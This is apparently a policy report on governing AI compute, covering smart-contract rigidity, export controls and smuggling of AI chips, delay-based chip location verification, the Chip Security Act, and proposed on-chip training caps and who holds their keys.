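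Some newer networks can intervene much faster. In May 2025 an attacker took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui has only about a hundred validators, the operators who approve transactions, and within hours they were refusing transactions from the attacker's accounts. This froze about $160 million, but the attacker had already moved the rest to Ethereum. The method resembled the block Ethereum considered in 2016, except that Sui's validators could reject a transaction based on its sender, without running it first. A week later, holders of about 90 per cent of the voting power approved a software change that moved the frozen money without the attacker's signature. Cetus's customers benefited because the group with the power to intervene was small enough to act quickly. The same validators could freeze an honest user's account, and only their restraint or a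 court would stop them.

### Software that nobody can unplug

Some developers have tried to leave no key holder. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that pools deposits from many users and lets each withdraw the same amount to a different address, which hides the link between deposit and withdrawal. Its developers could update the pools at first, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove at least 20 of the programs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it, and six users sued.

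The sanctions law allows the government to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Willett (2024) held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. They were not contracts either, because a contract needs at least two parties and these programs had no operator on the other side. Willett rejected the lower court's comparison to a vending machine because the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash would be "powerless to stop" the North Koreans even if they wanted to. The sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans either, because they could still withdraw their money.

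The ruling interprets a 1977 statute, and Willett left it to Congress to write a new one. The ruling also concerns only the software, not the people involved with it. American prosecutors had already charged two of the developers with money laundering, and Dutch authorities had arrested a third. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

According to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, developers who build in a way to upgrade their programs may expose them to sanctions. This gives developers a legal reason to discard the key that allows upgrades, even though they would need it to fix a bug or respond to misuse. A key holder is also useful to a regulator, because a court can give that person an order.

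### What people lose with flexible terms

Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, argues that automated enforcement removes two useful kinds of flexibility. In an ordinary contract, vague terms such as "commercially reasonable" let the parties sign now and work out the details when they know more, with a court to help if they disagree. The parties can also decide how strictly to enforce the terms. For example, a supplier may overlook a late payment to keep a good customer. A smart contract needs exact conditions from the start, which are expensive to draft, and it applies them every time.

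Loan agreements show why this discretion is useful. Many contain a covenant that lets the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower breaks some condition. Wall notes that lenders usually respond to a breach by renegotiating. Borrowers benefit too, because a lender with this protection offers better terms at the outset. A program that automatically called in the loan after every breach would ruin some borrowers whom the lender would rather keep in business.

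Sklaroff concludes that smart contracts suit only the simplest transactions, where the parties can define performance completely. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he predicts that companies will keep a traditional master agreement and leave only well-defined parts to code.

Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, objects that people use contracts for much more than enforcement, and that code that executes every term leaves no room for these other uses. Couples sign clauses penalising infidelity to make their expectations clear, even though many courts won't enforce them. Businesspeople leave terms vague to keep a long relationship stable, as the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found in an interview study published in 1963. Others choose not to use a right they could enforce, which gives them something to bargain with later.

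These objections are strong when both parties gain from some leniency, but weaker when the contract protects outsiders. If a cloud company overlooks an AI developer's breach to keep the developer as a customer, the public bears the risk. Levy also grants that automatic enforcement might help people who cannot afford to go to court.

### Why anyone would want the rigidity

Defenders of smart contracts answer that a promise is more believable when its maker cannot get out of it. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (Raskin, 2017) uses the same image of Ulysses at the mast that Günther applies to law. Suppose Abby's policy pays $10,000, and Bob thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she would refuse to pay and that suing her would not be worth the trouble. Once the heatwave comes, her promise on paper is worth $8,000 to him, while money locked in a program is worth the full $10,000.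 He should be willing to pay a higher premium for the locked version, so Abby gains from being unable to back out. The benefit is greatest between strangers, who have no shared history.

O'Hara counters that the law deliberately lets people break contracts. A party that finds a much better use for its resources can usually pay damages instead of performing, which benefits that party and leaves the other no worse off. But this argument works only where money can make up for the breach. It gives little reason to let a developer skip a safety evaluation and pay afterwards, because the people put at risk may be impossible to compensate.

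The fork weakened the defenders' case less for Bob than for large investors. Nobody would split a network over a $10,000 insurance policy, so Bob can still count on the code. The DAO's members were numerous and rich enough to get the rules changed. If a lock stopped a frontier AI developer's training run, the developer would be more like those members than like Bob, because it would have billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to lobby whoever could release the lock.

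The parties can also write an exception into the program at the start, for instance by letting an arbitrator suspend a payment. Werbach and Cornell acknowledge this option but say it sacrifices some of the decentralisation and efficiency that made smart contracts attractive. An arbitrator would have given Parity's customers someone to ask for help. But the parties would have to trust the arbitrator to refuse most requests and to keep the key safe.

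## Tracking exported AI chips: licence conditions and location checks

Officials enforce American controls on exported AI chips through licences and prosecutions, unlike The DAO's rules, which its code executed automatically. Once a chip leaves the seller's warehouse, the government cannot reliably track it, so some members of Congress want location checks. These checks could also help inspectors look for undeclared data centres, which attestation alone cannot rule out.

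### Whom the licence binds

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia designs most of those that matter for large AI models. To ship advanced GPUs to a controlled destination, an exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The buyer may need another licence to send the chips on to another country or pass them to someone else in the same country. BIS does not presume approval for any of these licences, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the tracking bill now before Congress. The buyer usually also signs an end-user statement, naming who will use the chips and where, and promising not to divert them.

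These duties bind the seller, the buyer and any middlemen, but the Chinese developer that ends up with smuggled chips has usually signed nothing. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison, and the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Authorities can impose these penalties only after someone discovers that the chips have moved.

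### How the controls have leaked

Smugglers usually exploit the resale of exported chips. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the typical route in Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, then smugglers relabel them and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000.

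Customs records don't include smuggled chips, so the figures come from investigations of particular routes. According to Transformer, the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 to 33,000 chips, or 100,000 to 133,000 a year if the pace held. This rough estimate leaves out any chips the reporters could not trace.

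In March 2026 the Justice Department charged people tied to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels. On 25 March the department announced another case, in which two Americans and a Chinese national allegedly plotted to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip, so the 600 may be servers. Dummy servers might fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, but they would fail a check that requires signing a message with a real chip's private key.

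A seller can also weaken a control without breaking it, by designing a chip that falls just below the legal threshold. The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market that were still powerful but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the department dropped the connection test and set limits on total performance and on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then offered the H20, which was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but had fast memory, a combination better suited to running models than to training them.

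Nvidia complied with each rule, and Chinese customers still got useful chips. A location check would not have helped, since those chips were in China lawfully. The government has also loosened the limits. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20.

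A Chinese company may not need to import chips if it can rent time on them in another country. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that BIS issued rules in November 2026 to prevent this. Companies now need a licence to export advanced semiconductors to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion.

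### Timing a reply

Satellite positioning seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but the signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre. They are also easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who did it for about $200. Internet addresses are no safer, because the chip's owner can route traffic through another country. IAPS therefore favours timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. A simple version has four steps:

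1. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, much as it would for attestation, and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled.

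If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed, the chip's maximum distance D from the landmark is

D = v × t / 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 1,000 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, and at most 1,500 km away through any medium. The measured time includes the time the chip spends computing its signature, which can only increase the calculated maximum distance.

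IAPS illustrates the method with real internet measurements between data centres, using a landmark in Osaka.

| Round trip to Osaka | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 9.33 ms (chip in Tokyo) | 933 km | about 1,400 km |
| 48.48 ms (chip in Shanghai) | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km |

The fibre limit puts the Tokyo chip too close to Osaka to be plausibly in China. The second chip could be almost anywhere in East Asia. Its slow reply does not prove that it is in China, but a Japanese buyer who had registered it in Tokyo would need to explain the delay.

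The fibre limit assumes that a cheater's signals travel no faster than they would through fibre. Radio and laser links through the air carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious inspector might prefer the vacuum limit. But under that limit, the honest chip in Tokyo could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka, and the check could not rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,370 km from Osaka. Based on some experiments with real landmarks, IAPS suggests that the vacuum limit might fail honest chips more than half the time. Closer landmarks would help. If a landmark in Tokyo received a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 300 km of it even under the vacuum limit.

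### Ways to cheat the clock

Added delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler in Shanghai gains nothing by slowing the chip's replies to Osaka. Putting another computer in Osaka to answer for the chip does not work either. That computer lacks the chip's private key, so it would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature.

Delaying replies is more useful to an attacker when the system tries to pinpoint a chip, because a slower reply makes the chip appear farther away. An attacker can shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. In one set of attacks that IAPS cites, researchers moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. An inspector who only needs to rule out forbidden countries can avoid most of this problem by counting every slow reply as a failure.

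Faster links are a greater threat near borders. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits at routers, so the inspector has to allow some extra time for chips that are where their owners say they are. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. If a landmark in Gdańsk accepts any reply within 2 milliseconds, a chip up to 200 km away by fibre could pass, including one in Kaliningrad on a fairly direct private line. IAPS estimates that such a line rents for roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which someone running thousands of chips could afford. To tell the two places apart, the inspector would have to reject replies slower than about 1 millisecond, and many chips that really are in Gdańsk might then fail.

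An attacker could also take over a landmark and make it report false times. Research that IAPS cites found that manipulating a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would give more precise readings, but Chinese agents could get physical access to them.

A stolen signing key would defeat the timing test, because the test measures the distance to whatever device holds the key, which may not be the chip. If a smuggler extracted the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could sign every reply while the chip worked in China. Each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip. Nvidia's hardware should make each extraction difficult, but smugglers have the chips and can take as long as they like.

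### What a passed check leaves open

A chip in Kuala Lumpur passes the location check whether its user is in the same building or in Beijing, which is why BIS needed a separate rule on remote access. The check also doesn't show what the chip is running, which could be a weather forecast or a training run far above the example rule's 10²⁶ operations. A regulator that knew where all of a developer's chips were would know roughly how much training the developer could do, but not how much it had done.

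The reply also gives the chip's position only when the chip sends it, so the inspector has to keep asking. The owner can disconnect the chip or block the messages at any time. An inspector with a register of chips and buyers then knows which chip has stopped replying and whom to ask, but not where the chip is. IAPS argues that a central register would make large-scale cheating much harder, because a smuggler would need chips registered near where they secretly operate.

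### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for exported AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up text from July, shows the deadline changed to one year.

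Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later version on 28 June 2026. Within a year of enactment, every covered chip that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The Secretary of Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
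- periodic certifications from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another firm the Secretary considers reliable, stating that all the chips are accounted for;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip);
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

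The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so some exporters might never have to use pings. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need only be periodic. An owner who knows when inspectors will arrive has time to move incriminating equipment. The dummy server case makes this a serious objection. Unannounced visits would help, and so would having each chip on the site sign a message.

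The text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or physical changes to the hardware for location verification. It does not prohibit these measures, and the Secretary would keep any other enforcement powers that existing export law provides. But Congress would be mandating only a control that provides evidence of a chip's location, not controls that block its use. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would give a regulator no information about the domestic data centres of American AI developers.

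The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to write a rule under which BIS would be notified whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations. In Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" that reporting duty. If Commerce left it out, a company could learn that a chip had stopped responding and have no duty under that rule to tell the government.

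Under the June text, the Secretary could also waive any of the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. This would give the Secretary control over the scheme as a whole, although Nvidia or another company might run the checks.

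The Chip Security Act's progress now depends on the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Chow reported plans to add the Act and two other export-control bills to the Senate version. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed including a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, and that Congress might release the combined package within days. As of early December 2026, the Chip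 Security Act therefore had a good chance of passing but was not yet law.

### Nvidia's own tracking tool

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had finished legislating, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool, introduced in 2025, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

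Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence as a free managed service and publishes a version of the code, according to Martin. The customer has to take part, and BIS relies on the evidence the tool produces. Nvidia designs the chips, runs the service and decides which customers must use it, and it makes its money by selling more chips. It has a reason to catch smugglers, who could cause it to lose export licences, but also a reason not to make large customers uncomfortable.

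Nvidia now requires neoclouds to use the tool as a condition of doing business with it, but Nvidia's own commitment to this requirement is voluntary unless Congress or BIS makes it compulsory. Nvidia announced the requirement in a week when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress about Chinese access to its chips, and the pressure from Congress may not last.

The requirement may also miss some of the most likely smugglers, because Grunewald's typical offender is a shell company or distributor, which might not count as a neocloud. The tool now covers 100,000 GPUs, equal to only ten shipments of the largest size he describes. Nvidia has confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry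 Group's Doubts* (2026).

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account.

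Other evidence supports Foster's recollection, which would be weak evidence on its own because he sponsored the bill. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, points to Nvidia documentation showing that the necessary key is already inside the processors. Critics of the original 180-day deadline argued that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, but IAPS estimated that a firmware update could be ready in as little as six months.

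The association has a stronger argument about hostile users. A demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how the system would perform against stolen keys, private fibre lines or captured landmarks. IAPS itself expects sophisticated opponents to evade the checks some of the time. In July 2025 the association and other industry groups asked for a technical feasibility review before any mandate. Huizenga's June text partly meets this request by requiring Commerce to consult industry, assess the possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days.

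Cost is a weak objection to the landmarks. IAPS first estimated that a software-only scheme would need several dozen landmarks at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate that Transformer cites assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is small beside $1 billion of smuggled chips in three months. But these estimates leave out the cost to honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American hardware company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the new licensing rules. He would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval.

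His answer suggests a bargain that could make tracking more acceptable, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to refuse licences for a whole region. Huizenga's text calls for Commerce to recommend easier export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but does not guarantee them.

### Trust and the H20 dispute

Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. Foreign buyers might also worry that an American tracking tool could later be used for more than tracking. If enough of them switched to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, the United States would lose sales and the ability to see where the world's AI chips are. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale, which limits how quickly this could happen.

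That year Chinese authorities raised the possibility that Nvidia's H20 contained backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get in or take control. The proposed tracking law appears to have added to their suspicion. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued against building them in. Delay-based verification needs neither, because the landmark estimates the chip's distance from how long its reply takes. The reply need not reveal anything about the data the chip is processing.

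This answer explains the method well, but it cannot fully settle what a particular chip does. Buyers can read the published code for Fleet Intelligence, but they cannot easily confirm that the chip's hardware and firmware contain nothing else. But China has a commercial interest in steering its companies towards domestic chips, so its accusation is not good evidence that a backdoor existed.

Suspicion about where tracking might lead has more basis. IAPS lists remote shutdown and throttling among the actions that location checks could later support. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require advanced GPUs to have licences to operate and a system to verify the licence before a chip could connect. The present bill excludes kill switches, but that does not bind a future Congress.

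### From a failed check to a penalty

Location verification provides evidence of where a chip is, but enforcement still depends on law. A chip that fails the check keeps working, and its owner faces no consequences until BIS, a prosecutor or the seller acts.

Evidence from tracking can deter smuggling by raising the expected penalty above the smuggler's profit. Suppose a smuggler makes a profit equal to half the value of a consignment and faces a civil penalty of twice its value. The penalty deters the sale if the chance of having to pay it is above 25 per cent. If better tracking raises that chance from 10 to 40 per cent, the expected penalty rises from a fifth of the consignment's value to four-fifths, which is more than the profit.

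This works only if the smuggler has something to lose. A shell company with no assets can ignore the fine and close. In that case, officials need evidence that identifies people they can arrest, or a distributor that cannot stay in business without further supplies from Nvidia. Checks also need to happen quickly, because discovering that the first consignment is missing might let the seller stop the second, though it would do little about the chips already in China.

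Officials also have to follow up the alerts. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to add work for about ten full-time BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If exporters tracked 500,000 chips and 1 per cent missed a monthly check for innocent reasons, each of the ten would have 500 false alarms a month to handle, as well as regulations to write and licences to process. They would have to concentrate on patterns, such as a whole consignment missing its checks in the same week.

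Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubted that this concern would last. The administration has since approved H200 sales to China, while Congress has moved towards tighter limits, so the administration may license chips that Congress wants to keep out of China.

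## Limits on training built into the chip

A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but a developer in a permitted country could pass the check and still carry out a training run of any size. The most ambitious proposals would build a limit on the size of training runs into the chip itself, which would stop any run that exceeded it. So far, such limits exist mainly as designs.

### A metered allowance

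The simpler design is offline licensing, in which a chip runs for a metered amount of use and then needs a newly signed licence. It is called "offline" because the licence can arrive by any route, even on a storage device carried into the data centre. The chip has to stop by default when no new licence arrives, because its owner could block a regulator's stop signal.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works this out at the level of circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit across the chip, each doing a small but essential job such as routing data. Each block would go through the same cycle:

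1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authoriser, who signs a licence that is valid only for that number. This prevents anyone from using an old licence twice.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

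An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, then repeat the process on each additional chip, whereas attacking a computer system usually requires finding only one weakness.

The blocks would take up little space. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Their share of the chip's area would be about the same, assuming all transistors are of similar size. Each block would have little room to spare, because the signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which leaves only about 4,000 for everything else. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari considers this budget tight once designers add protection against attacks such as jolting the voltage to make a chip skip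 a check. But even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, the blocks would take up only 5 per cent of the chip.

A greater weakness is that the allowance covers every operation, whatever its purpose. A developer with a week's allowance on 100,000 chips could use it to answer customers' questions or to train one very large model, and the authoriser would need other evidence to tell which.

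The authoriser's private key is also an attractive target. Anyone who stole it could license any chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy would eventually stop every chip from working. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign. Building the public key into the circuit protects it from tampering, but chips already in use could not switch to a new key after a theft.

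### A second processor to check the first

A more elaborate design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, can apply different rules to different kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which would check them against a set of rules.

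If someone tried to break into the enclosure, it would erase the private key that the guarantee processor uses to sign its reports. It could also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it, much as the later locks on nuclear weapons disable the weapon. The ruleset is software, so the people in charge of it could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

A flexHEG can be a blocking control or an evidence control, which signs statements about what the chip has done. In the original plan, chips would have enforced the rules entirely by themselves and reported nothing. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible, at least at first. One reason is that a chip cannot detect a user's intentions. For example, a search for security holes in software looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A compute cap is easier to enforce because it only requires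 counting operations.

### One training run, from start to block

A developer training a model on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the example rule's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the guarantee processors could count these operations.

Before the run, the developer turns every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor starts counting operations from zero. During training, the chips constantly exchange partial results. The sending chip's guarantee processor attaches a log to each result, listing every chip that contributed and how many operations it had performed. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, and if both list the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

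A running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, B would report a total of 3,000. Chip A would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. The log avoids this because it lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. At 28 bytes per chip, a log for the whole cluster takes less than 3 megabytes.

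On the 29th day the total reaches 10²⁶ operations, and the guarantee processors block further training of the model. The outside evaluator then tests it. If the evaluator is satisfied and signs a licence for up to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, training can continue for another 116 days. If the evaluator refuses or cannot be reached, the developer can use the chips for other work but cannot continue the run.

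A developer might try to evade the cap by copying the half-trained model out of the cluster and loading it back in as if it were new training data, so that the count restarts from zero. To prevent this, the guarantee processors log everything that comes in from outside. The rule might require an auditor to inspect the data, or a three-month wait between registering the data's fingerprint and using it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with this wait, reaching 10²⁷ operations in instalments of 10²⁶ would take at least 30 months.

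The developer could also move the model to chips without a guarantee processor, unless the rules kept its weights encrypted whenever they left the cluster. Or it could train several smaller networks separately, each below the cap, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to produce a weaker system than a single large run would. They suggest that regulators watch for many similar runs happening at the same time.

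### How far off these chips are

Ansari published a taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. Seven monitor how people use computing power, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale and gives some two ratings because different versions are at different stages.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
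| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG reports, off-switches |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to a product | Several governments signing before a training run can start |

The mechanisms that treaties need most, including on-chip counting and off-switches, are among the least developed. A national regulator can send inspectors into a domestic data centre or order a cloud company to open its records. Rival states have no such authority over each other, so they need hardware that works even when its owner is hostile.

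Ansari expects the critical mechanisms to take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. If chip makers had started in April 2026, they would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. Petrie and Aarne give a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. They allow one to four years for design and the rest for new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. If the world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly than it has recently, the older chips would stay useful for longer.

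Modifying the network card that connects existing chips would be faster and might take two to four years if the integration goes smoothly, but the card would be easier to separate from the chip than a circuit inside it. Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a major effort at $10 million to $100 million. According to the forum post *Can hardware save us from software*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and an early prototype worked in a demonstration that month, but the technology was not ready for deployment.

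Delay also makes it harder for governments to require such chips. They can do so fairly easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but if China or others build up their own production, buyers will have other suppliers.

### What a fixed cap permits later

Better training methods let developers get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If h is this halving time in months, a cap of C operations permits, after t months, a model that would have needed

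C × 2^(t/h)

operations when the cap began. For a cap of 10²⁶ and a halving time of eight months, the results are:

| Years after the cap begins | Original compute needed for the best model the cap permits | Cap needed to hold performance constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

Because the limit is rigid, after three years the chips would still stop every run at exactly 10²⁶ operations, but the models they permitted would be equivalent to ones trained with 23 times that many operations when the limit was set. This estimate is uncertain because Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a three-year figure of about 6 to 150 times. Their data also ended in 2023, so progress may be faster or slower now.

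Hardware delays add to the problem. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, a cap fixed at the start of a five-and-a-half-year rollout would be about 300 times too loose by the end. Old chips without locks would benefit from the same efficiency gains.

The European Union's AI Act sets a similar fixed threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Better methods make models below this threshold more capable. But the compute used to train frontier models has also doubled about every six months, so more and more models cross the threshold, including many no longer near the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would spare their developers these duties but leave more capable models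 outside the rules.

The Act deals with this partly through human judgement. Article 51(3) lets the European Commission update the threshold, but no formula updates it automatically. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. A fixed cap built into a chip allows neither updates nor case-by-case decisions.

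Developers can also stay below a legal threshold through "distillation": training a large model, never releasing it, and using its output to train a smaller one that they sell. A flexHEG might detect this better than a law that relies on self-reported totals, because its log would show that the large model's output was used to train the smaller one. But no training cap covers the extra compute a developer can use while a model is answering questions, and that compute can also make the model more capable.

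### Who gets to renew the rules

To keep the cap current, the flexHEG designers propose rulesets that expire, perhaps three months after taking effect. A chip whose rules had expired would lock until its owner installed the new version. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, training efficiency improves by about 30 per cent in three months, so a cap that officials revised every quarter would never be far out of date.

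This solves much of the rigidity problem by giving the key holder more power. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who could set the rules would gain a lot of control over how people use the chips, at very little cost. A government that held the only key could tighten the rules to hurt a rival's companies, or shut down their chips by not renewing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares ways for states to share this power. A developer, its regulator and an outside evaluator would face similar choices if they held the keys.

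| Arrangement | What it protects against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver signs each change | One group imposing rules on another | The approver most willing to take risks can block stricter rules |
| A set number of votes is enough | One member blocking everything | A coalition writes rules that target one member |
| A majority can extend expiring rules | One member stopping all the chips by refusing to sign | With three members, any two can make demands of the third |
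| Rules can only become looser | Owners facing new restrictions | Nobody can tighten the rules when a new danger appears |
| Expired chips fall back to basic permitted uses | A complete shutdown | Nobody can reliably repair a loophole in the basic rules |

In the second arrangement, a state's power to block changes depends on how many votes it holds. If changes need six votes out of nine, a state needs at least four to block them alone. According to the paper, major states will probably insist on enough votes for a veto. The fourth arrangement would reassure chip owners but is a poor fit for compute caps, because a cap has to fall over time just to hold performance constant.

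The paper's basic proposal combines the first and third arrangements. All approvers must sign any change to the rules, but if they cannot agree, a majority can extend the existing ones. If a single signature could extend the rules, a state could publicly accept a stricter cap and secretly keep the old rules running in its own data centres. Chips could attest which version they were using, but the state might claim that some had gone missing in transit.

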